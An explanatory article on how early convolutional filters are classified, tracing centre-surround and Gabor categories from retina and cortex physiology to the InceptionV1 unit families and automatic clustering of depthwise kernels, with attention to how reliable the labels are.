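# Centre-surround and other types of early convolutional filter: how they are classified and how reliable the classifications are

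## Filters, receptive fields and the centre-surround pattern

A convolutional neural network learns from examples to classify images or do other tasks with them. It processes a picture in layers, and each layer computes new grids of numbers from those the previous layer produced. In the first few layers the computations are local and fairly simple. One filter responds to a dark-to-light edge at a certain angle, another to a border between orange and blue, and another to a small bright spot on a dark ground. Researchers sort these early filters into types and have borrowed many of the names from the physiology of vision. "Centre-surround", which is among the oldest, describes a detector that compares a spot with the ring around it. Physiologists arrived at the idea in the early 1950s, when they recorded from the retinas of cats and frogs.

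Classifying early filters helps researchers explain how a trained network reaches its answers. Once they have sorted the early units into types such as edge detectors and colour-contrast detectors, as one group did by hand for Google's network InceptionV1, they can more easily describe the later layers in terms of those types. Such a description depends on the labels being right, and judging the labels requires some knowledge of what a filter computes and where the categories came from.

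### How a convolutional layer computes a response

An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue channels. A kernel is a much smaller grid of weights, often 3×3 or 7×7. The layer lays the kernel over one patch of a channel, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it shifts the kernel by a pixel or more and repeats the sum. Because the input has several channels, each output needs several kernels, one per input channel, and together these make up a filter. The layer adds the sums from all the kernels of the filter, adds a constant (the bias), and in most networks replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is rectification. Written out, the response of unit $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is

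$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v}w_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is input channel $c$, $w_{k,c}$ is the kernel that filter $k$ applies to that channel, $u$ and $v$ run over the positions in the kernel, and $b_k$ is the bias. A negative bias acts as a threshold, since the weighted sum has to exceed it before any response appears. A positive bias gives the unit a resting response, which a stimulus can lower as well as raise.

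The filter produces one number at each position, and the resulting grid is one channel of the layer's output. "Unit" means that whole channel, which follows the same response rule at every position. Many papers call it a neuron. A unit's receptive field at a given position is the part of the original image that can affect its response there. The term also refers to the pattern of excitation and inhibition within that part. In the first layer, the receptive field is the same size as the kernel. It grows with depth, so a 3×3 kernel on top of another 3×3 layer covers 5×5 pixels of the image.

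First-layer filters are easy to visualise. Each has three kernels, for red, green and blue, so one can rescale the weights to the range of pixel values and display the three grids as a single colour picture. A light stripe beside a dark one indicates an edge detector. The picture also shows the pattern the filter responds to most strongly, because among all patches of equal total energy, the one proportional to the weights gives the largest weighted sum.

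A second-layer filter cannot be shown as a colour picture in this way, because it may have 64 kernels, one for each first-layer unit. A large weight in the kernel for first-layer unit 17, for example, means that the second-layer unit responds more strongly when unit 17 is active at that position, so the weight's meaning depends on what unit 17 responds to. If both layers were linear, one could multiply their weights together into a single equivalent filter on the pixels, but the rectification between them prevents this. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, instead fed the network a uniform, nearly black image and computed how much a second-layer unit's response would change with each pixel. The result is a colour picture, but it holds only for small changes around that one image, and they found the pictures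 noisy enough for two observers to disagree about them.

Some architectures use depthwise kernels, each of which acts on one channel and produces one output channel. A separate step, typically a 1×1 convolution, then mixes the channels. This design is usually chosen because it needs fewer weights. With 64 channels in and out and 3×3 kernels, an ordinary layer has 36,864 weights, while the depthwise version has 576 for the kernels and 4,096 for the mixing. Depthwise filters are also easier to classify, because each is a single grid whose spatial shape is visible at any depth of the network. However, the shape doesn't reveal what the input channel represents. A depthwise kernel with a positive middle and a negative rim compares a spot with its surroundings in whatever quantity the channel carries, which in a deep layer could be something like the presence of fur.

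### Recordings from the retina and the cortex

H. K. Hartline defined the receptive field of a fibre in the frog's optic nerve as the area of retina on which light must fall to make the fibre fire. He found essentially the same type of response throughout a single field. Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, found that in the cat the response varied within a field. He placed an electrode on a single ganglion cell (the fibres of these cells form the optic nerve) and moved a 0.2 mm wide spot of light over the nearby retina. In one cell, light close to the electrode caused firing when it came on. With the spot half a millimetre away, the cell fired only when the light went off, and at a position in between it fired at both moments. A typical cell had a central "on" region surrounded by an "off" region, an arrangement called on-centre. Other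 cells had the reverse arrangement, called off-centre.

Frog ganglion cells also have concentric receptive fields. Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1966), in *The Contrast Sensitivity of Retinal Ganglion Cells of the Cat*, credit Barlow's *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina* (1953) with this finding and with evidence that these cells sum light linearly across the whole field.

Many of the receptive fields Kuffler mapped were irregular, some had gaps with isolated sensitive spots beyond them, and the relative areas of centre and surround varied greatly. The pattern also changed with the lighting. A brighter background suppressed the surround's type of response first, and some cells then gave pure "on" or pure "off" responses wherever he probed. In one cell, lowering the background light from 19 to 4 metre-candles turned an "on" response into an "on-off" one. He did find both components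 in every field, but only after a careful search. More than fifty years later, Geffen, de Vries and Meister (2007) reported in *Retinal Ganglion Cells Can Rapidly Change Polarity from Off to On* that many salamander ganglion cells switch from off-type to on-type for about 100 milliseconds when the image shifts far outside their receptive field. So even in the retina, where the category originated, a cell's type depends on the conditions under which it is measured.

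The oriented categories come from the striate, or primary visual, cortex, the next stage of the visual pathway that physiologists explored in detail. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded several hundred units there and studied 45 of them for two to nine hours each. They again found separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, but these were long and narrow, typically a central strip with an opposing strip on either side. One unit with a vertical excitatory strip responded strongly to an upright slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long. The same slit had no effect when horizontal, because it then covered only a little of the excitatory strip and much more of the inhibitory flanks. A spot 8° across, which covered the whole field, had no effect either. In other units Hubel and Wiesel could find only two regions, one excitatory and one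 inhibitory, side by side. The position of a light-dark boundary was critical for one such unit, and a slight shift of the light into the inhibitory region abolished its response.

Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, later found very similar cell types in monkeys, where a small proportion of the cells responded selectively to colour. Receptive fields are therefore round in the retina and in the relay station behind it, the lateral geniculate nucleus, and then elongated in the cortex. Trained networks do not usually reproduce this order. Harris and colleagues point out that oriented edge detectors typically appear in the early layers without a centre-surround stage before them. The physiological names therefore describe shapes that recur in networks, but they are not evidence that networks process images in the same order as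 the visual system.

### The two standard formulas

The difference of Gaussians, or DoG, is the usual formula for a centre-surround field. Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, trace it to R. W. Rodieck's work of 1965. In the notation of Enroth-Cugell and Robson, with $x$ and $y$ measured from the middle of the field, the weight at each point is

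$$\mathrm{DoG}(x,y)=k_c\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/r_c^2}-k_s\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/r_s^2}$$

The first term is the centre mechanism and the second is the surround. The strengths $k_c$ and $k_s$ are the peak heights of the two bell-shaped curves. The radii $r_c$ and $r_s$ are their widths, measured as the distance from the middle at which each curve has fallen to about 37% of its peak. For an on-centre field, $r_s$ is larger than $r_c$ and $k_c$ is larger than $k_s$. Reversing the signs of both terms gives an off-centre field. Both curves peak in the middle, so the "surround" is a broad disc. The ring appears only after the subtraction, at distances where the narrow curve has fallen close to zero and the wide one has not.

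Each curve has a total weight of $\pi k r^2$, so if $k_c r_c^2=k_s r_s^2$ the two totals cancel and even illumination has no net effect. For example, radii of 1 and 2 balance with strengths of 4 and 1. The combined weight is then 3 at the middle and changes sign at a distance of about 1.36. Babaiee and colleagues impose the same balance on the fixed kernels they add to image classifiers, so they can calculate the widths from the centre's radius and its ratio to the surround's, without searching for good values.

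Enroth-Cugell and Robson tested how well a difference of two Gaussians (DoG) fits real cells with gratings, which are patterns of stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. In each of 21 cat ganglion cells, they measured the contrast that a drifting grating needed to evoke a fixed small response at a range of stripe widths. The DoG described the results satisfactorily in every cell. All 21 were X-cells, which sum light approximately linearly. A grating at certain positions can appear and disappear without any response from an X-cell, because the gain in light on one half of the field cancels the loss on the other. Y-cells have no such positions and fire both when the grating appears and when it disappears. They also came in on-centre and off-centre varieties, and they outnumbered X-cells 103 to 25 among the cells recorded. A cell can therefore be centre-surround even though no weighted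 sum of light, DoG or other, predicts its responses.

For oriented fields the standard formula is the Gabor filter, a striped wave under a Gaussian envelope:

$$G(x,y)=A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

$$x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$$

The angle $\theta$ rotates the pattern, so that $x'$ runs across the stripes and $y'$ along them. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance from one light stripe to the next, $A$ is the strength, and $\sigma$ is the width of the envelope, which determines how many stripes are visible. The aspect ratio $\gamma$ sets the envelope's length, and when it is below 1 the field is longer along the stripes than across them. The phase $\varphi$ shifts the stripes under the envelope. At 0° an excitatory strip lies between inhibitory flanks, which matches a light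 bar. At 90° the field has an excitatory half next to an inhibitory half and matches an edge. Hubel and Wiesel found cells of both kinds.

The formulas for Gabor and difference-of-Gaussians (DoG) filters look very different, but they can produce similar shapes. A Gabor filter with a wavelength much longer than its envelope is a blob with hardly any stripes, and a DoG stretched in one direction becomes oriented. On a 3×3 grid, telling them apart may depend on one or two of the nine weights.

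### A worked example

A 3×3 kernel with +8 in the middle and −1 in the eight other places is a coarse on-centre pattern. If light pixels have brightness 1, dark pixels have brightness 0 and there is no bias, a flat light patch gives 8 − 8 = 0 because the weights add up to zero. A single light pixel under the middle gives 8. On a vertical edge with the middle on the light side, two of the three columns are light, so five of the −1 weights count and the result is 8 − 5 = 3. A horizontal edge also gives 3, with two light rows instead of two light columns.

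A kernel whose three columns contain −1, 2 and −1 gives a response of 3 on the same vertical edge, because the middle column contributes 6 and the outer column on the light side contributes −3. It gives no response on the horizontal edge, because every light row adds −1 + 2 − 1 = 0.

| Pattern under the kernel | +8 middle, −1 elsewhere | Columns −1, 2, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat light patch | 0 | 0 |
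| Single bright pixel in the middle | 8 | 2 |
| Vertical edge, middle on the light side | 3 | 3 |
| Horizontal edge, middle on the light side | 3 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, middle on the dark side | −3 | −3 |

Distinguishing the two kernels requires a second orientation as well as the vertical edge, so tests of centre-surround organisation have to vary the angle of the stimulus. Rectification turns the −3 in the last row into 0, so a network also needs an off-centre unit to detect a dark spot on a light background.

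The weights also need not sum to zero. Pillow's lecture slides *Early Vision* (2025) give a ganglion cell a centre weight of +5 and a total surround weight of −4. Uniform light of level 1 produces a response of 1, uniform light of level 2 produces 2, and a spot of level 1 on the centre alone produces 5. Near an edge between levels 2 and 1, the response rises to 3 on the brighter side and falls to 0 on the dimmer side. The cell exaggerates edges but still passes on some information about overall brightness, whereas a kernel whose weights sum to zero discards that information.

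### Opponency in space and in colour

Physiologists call a cell "opponent" if some stimuli excite it and others inhibit it. Harris and colleagues turned this into a test for artificial units and automated it for whole networks. They measure a unit's response to a black image as a baseline and compare it with the unit's responses to a set of stimuli that vary in one respect. The unit is opponent for that set if at least one stimulus raises its response above the baseline and at least one lowers it below. A unit is spatially opponent if it passes this test for gratings of different angle, stripe width and position, colour opponent if it passes for different hues, and double opponent if it passes for both.

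Spatial opponency is a wider category than centre-surround. Both kernels in the worked example qualify as spatially opponent on their raw sums, and they differ only in how the response depends on angle. The definition of opponency also requires inhibition, so a unit that responds to two opposite hues, such as red and cyan, does not necessarily qualify, because it might be excited by both.

The bias can change how a unit is classified even when the weights stay the same. With a bias of 0, the +8 kernel gives 0 for a black image, and rectification prevents any lower output. An experimenter who reads the rectified output would have to call this textbook on-centre unit non-opponent. With a bias of 4, the baseline is 4, the bright spot gives 12 and the dark side of an edge gives 1, so the unit would be classified as opponent.

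Physiologists often use "double opponent" in a narrower sense, for a cell that responds strongly to patterns of colour and weakly or not at all to a uniform field of colour. In one type of retinal cell, green light inhibits the centre and red light excites the surround. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* classes such a cell as single-opponent. The rule of Harris and colleagues would class it as double opponent, because uniform red excites it, uniform green inhibits it, and white light has opposite effects on its centre and surround. A percentage of double-opponent units in a network is therefore not directly comparable with a percentage from the older physiological literature.

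### What the label can mean

Researchers also study units through feature visualisation, in which a program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the image makes a chosen unit respond strongly. The resulting image shows one stimulus that excites the unit, but not what inhibits it.

Someone who calls a unit "centre-surround" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the unit's weights have opposite signs in the middle and at the rim, and that no direction stands out. For a first-layer filter or a depthwise kernel, one can check this by inspecting the weights or measuring how well a DoG fits them.

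A claim about the unit's responses is stronger, because it covers what happens when images with spots, rings and edges reach the unit through all the earlier layers. One second-layer unit that Harris and colleagues examined looked centre-surround in the gradient picture, with red and blue or magenta and cyan as its two colours. But when they tested it, it responded above the baseline to every grating and was classified as non-opponent for both space and hue. They suggest that "tuned to blue" may be a better description. The display may partly explain the mismatch, because after rescaling, a blue ring can mean either that blue light excites the unit there or only that it inhibits the unit less than red light does. The grating test could also be misleading, because the gratings were grey, and a unit that compares one colour in the middle with another around it could respond to them without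 ever dropping below the baseline.

The most ambitious claim, about the unit's role, is that later layers use its comparison of spot and ring to reach the network's answer. Neither the weights nor the responses can establish this. Babaiee and colleagues come closer with an experiment on whole networks. They trained classifiers on 100 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added fixed on-centre and off-centre kernels near the input. Accuracy averaged 44.4% over six runs, against 40.8% for the standard network and 41.3% for the modified architecture without the kernels. The kernels themselves evidently helped, at least in a small network with 500 training images per category. But because the experimenters added these kernels, the result doesn't show that a unit that arose through training plays the same part. Showing that would require intervening on the unit,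 for instance by setting its output to zero and measuring which answers change.

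## Sorting units by eye: the InceptionV1 families

The oldest way to sort a network's filters is to print the first layer's weights as small colour pictures and look at them. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did this in 2012 for AlexNet, which won that year's ImageNet competition. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11×11 pixels. Some look like stripes of various widths and angles, and others look like blobs of colour.

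AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches so that the network would fit on two graphics processors. The branches exchange no information until after the second layer. According to *Branch Specialization*, black-and-white Gabor filters formed on one branch and coarse colour detectors on the other. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw this division in every training run, whatever the random starting weights. They had not designed it, so at least the distinction between Gabor filters and colour detectors does not come from the judgement of the person sorting the pictures.

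Zeiler and Fergus (2014) used such pictures to find faults in AlexNet. Its first layer had very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, so they shrank the filters to 7×7 and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4. The new filters were more distinctive, and fewer of them were dead. The types of filter that appear therefore depend partly on the filter size and step the designer picks.

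Neither group assigned every filter to a type. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) attempted that in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* for the first 1,056 units of Google's network. These units are in five layers: conv2d0 (64 units), conv2d1 (64), conv2d2 (192), mixed3a (256) and mixed3b (480).

### How the team examined a unit

Olah and colleagues usually started from a feature visualisation, a synthetic image that makes a unit respond strongly. They also collected dataset examples, the real photographs or crops that produce the unit's largest responses. If the synthetic image shows a curve and the photographs show the rims of cups and wheels, the two kinds of evidence agree. But both come from the top of the unit's response range, so neither shows what a moderate response means.

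The other evidence is the unit's weights. Incoming weights show which units in the previous layer excite or inhibit it, and at which positions. Outgoing weights show which units receive its response. Because a grid of weights often links two units, the team ranked connections by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Readers of the published article can click on any unit to see its 50 strongest connections in each direction, which gives some protection against cherry-picked examples.

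The weights in mixed3a and mixed3b are harder to read because some branches use a 1×1 convolution to reduce the previous layer to a small number of channels before applying a 5×5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and treat the product as one connection. This ignores the rectification in between, so a "weight" between two units in those branches is an approximation.

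The project began as Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time on every unit in the network. He drafted the text, and colleagues contributed closer studies of some units, so many of the labels probably reflect one person's reading of the evidence.

### The families, layer by layer

The table gives approximate shares from the figures of Olah and colleagues. "Other" units are those they did not place in any family.

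| Layer | Units | Some of the larger families | Colour centre-surround |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor 44%, colour contrast 42%, other 14% | none |
| conv2d1 | 64 | low frequency 27%, Gabor-like 17%, colour contrast 16%, complex Gabor 14%, multicolour 14% | none |
| conv2d2 | 192 | colour contrast 21%, lines 17%, shifted lines 8%, textures 8% | 7% |
| mixed3a | 256 | textures 25%, high-low frequency 6%, brightness gradients 6% | 12% |
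| mixed3b | 480 | boundaries 8%, and many small families | 5% |

The first layer is the simplest. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) counts 28 Gabor filters in it. According to a newsletter review, Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, Gabor and colour-contrast units together make up about 85% of the layer. The colour-contrast units respond to one colour on one side and a nearly complementary colour on the other.

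Olah and colleagues found the same two families dominating the first layer of every vision model they had looked at, but they call InceptionV1's versions messy. They suggest that the training signal probably did not reach the early layers well. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity during training, and the Adam optimiser, both of which make deep networks easier to train. A later version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation has crisper first-layer filters, which fits this explanation, although they say they have no way of knowing whether it is correct. If it is, the 14% of unplaced units partly reflects the training methods of 2014.

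The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Rectification makes both necessary, as it does for on-centre and off-centre units.

The categories are already looser in the second layer. The largest family, "low frequency", contains units that respond to coarse patterns. "Gabor-like" units are less selective for orientation than Gabor filters. Some units still respond to colour contrast but tolerate more variation.

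Detectors for simple shapes first appear in conv2d2. About a quarter of its units respond better to one long line than to a patch of stripes. Others detect tiny curves, corners or diverging lines, and one detects very small circles. Many of these units also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape. For example, a line detector can respond to a small curve that touches its preferred line. In mixed3a, a quarter of the units detect textures, and small families detect curves, angles, eyes and precursors of fur. In mixed3b, Olah and colleagues find detectors for boundaries, spirals and patches of parting fur, and crude detectors for very small heads, alongside units that still seem quite low-level.

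### Colour centre-surround units

The first centre-surround family appears in conv2d2, the third layer. Its units respond to one colour in the middle and another, usually the opposite, around it. The rounded shares give about 13 centre-surround units in conv2d2, 30 in mixed3a and 25 in mixed3b, or roughly 70 of the 1,056 units. None of the main families corresponds to the retina's simple detector for a light spot on a dark background.

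The oriented filters are in the first layer and the centre-surround units appear two layers later, the reverse of the order in the visual system. The first layer's 7×7 filters are large enough to hold a spot and a ring, so kernel size doesn't explain the delay. The second layer could not have produced centre-surround units from the first by its weights alone, because its kernels are 1×1 and cannot compare neighbouring positions. The 3×3 kernels of the next layer, conv2d2, can. For example, such a kernel can build a red-on-cyan unit if a red-sensitive unit excites it at the middle position and inhibits it at the eight outer ones, while a cyan-sensitive unit does the opposite.

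Olah and colleagues add that these units are generally more sensitive to the centre than to the surround. Unlike a balanced difference of Gaussians, a unit with a dominant centre may still respond to a uniform patch of its centre colour, which makes it partly a plain colour detector. In feature visualisation, optimisation adds a ring to the image whenever the ring raises the response at all, so a strong surround and a weak one can produce much the same image. The InceptionV1 label does not rest on a test of inhibition like the one Harris and colleagues used.

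From mixed3a onwards, colour detectors often compare a colour with the absence of colour rather than its complement. In mixed3b, many centre-surround units also depend on whether there is any colour in the middle or the ring. The layers also contain "complex centre-surround" units, which have a pattern or texture in the middle. Olah and colleagues describe this family as broad and not very well defined.

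The evidence for how the network uses centre-surround units comes from their outgoing weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article from the same project, describes unit 276 of mixed3b, which responds to one texture surrounded by another. The unit has large weights from certain centre-surround and texture units in the previous layer, and also from units that detect a change from fine to coarse pattern. So at least some centre-surround units are used to build later units with more complicated centres and surrounds. The large weights show a strong connection, but not how much the classifier's output depends on it.

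### Labels that the wiring supports

For some families, the weights explain the units' behaviour well enough that the label no longer depends on a picture. Complex Gabor units in conv2d1 are the clearest example. Like ordinary Gabor filters, they respond to an edge at a given angle, but they are much less sensitive to the edge's exact position and to which side is dark. They are named after the "complex cells" of the visual cortex, which behave similarly.

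Each of these units takes excitation from several first-layer Gabor filters of similar orientation, including both members of a negative pair. Suppose a filter's weighted sum for some patch is $s$. Its partner then has the sum $-s$, and if their biases are zero, adding the two rectified responses gives

$$\max(0,s)+\max(0,-s)=|s|$$

which is the same whichever side of the edge is dark. One pair still has blind spots. As stripes drift across the patch, $s$ rises and falls like $\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is their position within a cycle, and $|s|$ drops to zero twice per cycle. A second pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, contributes $|\sin\varphi|$. The total $|\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|$ never leaves the range from 1 to about 1.41, so the response hardly depends on position. Real filters match this only roughly, but excitation from both members of a pair is what the label predicts,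 and it is there in the weights.

The weights are only part of the explanation. Between its first two convolutions, InceptionV1 has a max-pooling step that passes on only the largest response in each 3×3 neighbourhood. This gives every second-layer unit some tolerance to position, whatever its weights.

The black-and-white detector in mixed3a works by inhibition. Almost all its large weights are negative, and they come from colour-sensitive units. In outline,

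$$a=\max\Big(0,\;b-\sum_i w_i\,c_i\Big)$$

where the $c_i$ are the responses of the colour units, the $w_i$ are the strengths of the inhibition and $b$ stands for the unit's bias and any other positive input. With $b=1$ and every $w_i=2$, for example, a response of 0.5 from any one colour unit is enough to silence the detector. It computes something close to "no colour of any kind here". Olah and colleagues suggest that this is useful because greyscale photographs may be commoner in some ImageNet categories than in others. A feature visualisation would show a grey pattern and leave open whether the unit responds to the pattern or to the greyness, and here the weights decide it.

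A conference abstract, *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argues that explanations of this kind usually neglect inhibition. They typically describe an eye detector as built from curve detectors, and a curve detector from line detectors, through excitation alone. But about half the weights in a typical network are negative, and because of rectification their effects don't mirror those of the positive weights. This objection applies less to the black-and-white circuit than to families whose labels list only the parts that excite their units.

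Interpreting each of these circuits also depends on labelling its inputs correctly. Calling a unit a black-and-white detector because colour units inhibit it is justified only if those inputs really are colour units. One can check first-layer labels against pixels, but a label in mixed3b may depend on three or four layers of earlier labels.

Supporting a label well can take a lot of work, as it did for the high-low frequency detectors. These are fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine pattern on one side and coarse pattern on the other, as at the border between a sharp hummingbird and its blurred background. Nobody had expected them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* presents several different visualisations of each unit, all of which show the same contrast. The paper also tests the units on synthetic images with two textures, varying the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies.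 Each unit responded over a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. A factorisation of the incoming weights split the inputs into two groups, one for high and one for low frequencies, with nearly opposite spatial arrangements. Eight of the 20 mixed3b units most strongly connected to this family help detect boundaries.

In that analysis, one label also led to a wrong prediction. Unit 181 of conv2d2 is a texture-contrast detector, so it already compares two sides of its receptive field. If later units used that comparison, its weights to one high-low frequency detector should form a positive stripe down the middle, but they don't. The unit instead acts as another high-frequency input, perhaps because it responds more strongly to fine patterns in general. Similarly, later layers often seem to use the triangle detectors of mixed3a simply as detectors of several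 edges at once. Both labels may accurately describe what activates the units without reliably indicating how later layers use them.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. The artificial units responded to drawn curves approximately as the learned units do, across a range of radii and orientations. An account detailed enough to rebuild the units is much better evidence than a resemblance between pictures, but this one covers a single family, which the team had studied for far longer than most.

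### What the authors claim for the families

Olah and colleagues describe the families as ad hoc, human-defined collections of features that seem alike in some way. They suspect that some families are "real", while others are categories of convenience or ones in which they have low confidence. They mainly want the taxonomy to help researchers find their way around, and they compare making it to Mendeleev shuffling his cards of the chemical elements before anyone had a theory of the periodic table.

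The team also studied some units much more closely than others, devoting entire articles to some and a few minutes to many. In 2020, it estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. That coverage must include units examined for only a few minutes, so it is not a rate of correct labels.

Units are harder to classify in deeper layers. Many units in mixed3b cannot be described simply in terms of edges and colours, but are not yet specific to any object. Some seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things. Researchers have to give each such unit one name or leave it out of the taxonomy, even when it responds to several unrelated features.

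Olah and colleagues use feature visualisations the way a programmer uses variable names, as labels that are easier to remember than "unit 409". They do not claim that a visualisation captures all of a unit's behaviour, but a reader who scrolls through hundreds of them under neat headings can easily take them for more than labels. Other researchers have since measured how well such pictures predict behaviour.

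### A comparison with automatic labels

An automatic method, *Network Dissection*, already existed. It measures how well each unit's response matches the regions that people have labelled with concepts in Broden, a large image collection. The score is the overlap between the area where the unit responds strongly and the labelled area, divided by the total area the two cover. Each unit gets the concept with the highest score.

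Olah and colleagues compared these labels with their own for mixed3b and found many mismatches. Units that looked like curve, boundary or eye detectors in the dataset examples were weakly matched with something else, often an object that a network could hardly detect in such an early layer. For example, the method matched unit 372 most closely with "cat", but Olah and colleagues think it detects whiskers pointing left.

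This is largely because Network Dissection can only assign concepts that someone has marked in the images, and those do not include Gabor filters or colour contrast across an edge. In its published results for one first layer, only 13 of the 96 units match a concept above its threshold. One of these is labelled "sky" and five "veined", though "oriented edge" would describe first-layer filters better if it were on the list.

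Still, the example of unit 372 is weaker than it looks, because whiskers pointing left are mostly found on cats, so both labels may predict the same responses on ordinary photographs. Distinguishing them would require showing the unit whiskers without a cat, or a cat with its whiskers removed. Olah and colleagues rely on their own inspection, which is the method the comparison is supposed to assess. Network Dissection may give a unit the wrong label, but it applies one rule to every unit and anyone can repeat it. Human labellers can create the right label when they need it, but they can also label a pattern that isn't there.

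### One team, one network

The people who assigned the families already knew the physiological categories, saw all the evidence together, and defined the families while sorting units into them. The article reports no second labeller and no rate of agreement. Agreement can't be assumed, as the two observers in Harris and colleagues' study showed. It would be simple to run a blinded version in which one person wrote the definitions and others applied them to shuffled units without knowing the layer or the original label.

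Dey and colleagues came closest to an outside check. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, recorded a layer's responses at one random position in each, and used independent component analysis (ICA) to split the activity into 16 statistically independent components. Then they generated images along each component and looked for a property that changed. On an artificial bank of 28 Gabor filters, ICA recovered all three built-in properties (stripe frequency, angle and phase). Principal component analysis (PCA), a more common technique, missed the angle.

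For the real layers, they derived seven expected properties from the families of Olah and colleagues: the same three for Gabor filters, plus four colour contrasts, such as orange against blue. ICA found all seven in both conv2d0 and conv2d1. PCA missed two in conv2d0 and one in conv2d1.

This evidence is less independent than it sounds, because Dey and colleagues used the expected properties to choose between versions of their method and then read the images by eye. They warn of confirmation bias, since people notice a change more readily when they are looking for it. They had no expectations for the low-frequency, multicolour or hatch families, so they did not test those. The result supports the claim that the activity of the early layers varies along the properties that the taxonomy names, but it provides little evidence about whether the units fall into separate groups.

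The families may not have sharp boundaries. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) examined VGG-19, another image classifier, and tested what could change in an image without reducing a unit's response. One unit responded to a dark grid regardless of the position or orientation of its lines, which makes it a texture detector. Another was sensitive to the position of its pattern but still responded when the colour or scale changed, which makes it a shape detector. Other units fell on a spectrum between these two extremes. If InceptionV1 is similar, the 25% share of textures in mixed3a depends on where the labeller set the boundary, and the division between centre-surround units and plain colour detectors may also depend on the labeller's choice.

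The evidence for generality is stronger for some families than for others. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Entezari and Bair (2019), working separately with different methods and motives, had already found nearly the same category. They started from blur-sensitive cells in the monkey's cortex and found AlexNet units selective for boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. The taxonomy includes no such comparison across networks for colour centre-surround units, and the 7%, 12% and 5% are shares in a single trained network.

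A family can also be incomplete even when all its members are correctly classified. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found curve features that the hand-made family lacks. *Curve Detectors* had suggested that the family was complete, because it reports that the curve units together span all orientations.

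## Clustering millions of kernels by shape

The InceptionV1 families depend on one team's judgements about one network. A program can apply a single rule to many networks if it has something simple to compare, and depthwise kernels suit this well because their shape is visible at any depth. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) gathered more than a million of these kernels in each of two sizes, 5×5 and 7×7, from published networks trained on ImageNet. They report that a handful of shapes covers nearly all the kernels in some networks, and that on-centre and off-centre kernels are the most common. In InceptionV1, only about 70 of 1,056 units belong to the colour centre-surround family, so centre-surround filters would be far more important than the hand-made taxonomy suggests.

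The kernels come from every layer except the first, which is an ordinary convolution in these networks. In the newer designs, the first layer divides the image into patches and learns Gabor-like filters, so kernels in the next layer compare patches rather than pixels. In ConvNeXt, a 2022 image classifier with 7×7 depthwise kernels, each patch is 4 pixels wide, so a kernel in the next layer spans 28 pixels of the image.

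### How the sorting works

Two kernels can have the same pattern at different strengths, or differ only by a constant added to every weight. The method removes both differences at the start. It subtracts the mean weight from each kernel, a step known as centring, and rescales the result to length 1:

$$\tilde k=\frac{k-\bar k}{\lVert k-\bar k\rVert}$$

The 49 weights of a 7×7 kernel now add up to zero, so any 48 of them determine the last.

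The centred kernels then go into an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The encoder reduces each kernel through layers of 32, 16, 8 and 4 numbers to a code, a single number between 0 and 1, and the decoder expands that code back into a kernel. Training minimises the angle between the original and the reconstruction. Babaiee and colleagues acknowledge that a wider middle layer would reproduce the kernels more accurately, but they wanted codes they could lay out on a line and label.

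They decoded 500 evenly spaced codes along the line, displayed the resulting shapes side by side, then marked off stretches of this spectrum by hand and named them. "On-centre" and "off-centre" have their usual meaning. The "dx" and "dy" types look like the slope of a DoG in the horizontal or vertical direction, with a light blob beside a dark one. Older terminology would call them edge detectors. The second-derivative types resemble a bar with flanks of the opposite sign. A "cross" is an on-centre or off-centre kernel with arms along its middle row and column.

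The program assigns a kernel to a class without using the encoder. It decodes 10,000 evenly spaced codes, compares the kernel with each resulting shape and keeps the closest. If the cosine dissimilarity between the two is below a threshold, the kernel gets the name of the stretch where that shape lies. Otherwise it goes into the class "others". The threshold is 0.3 for 7×7 kernels but 0.2 for 5×5 kernels, because kernels with fewer weights tend to lie closer together.

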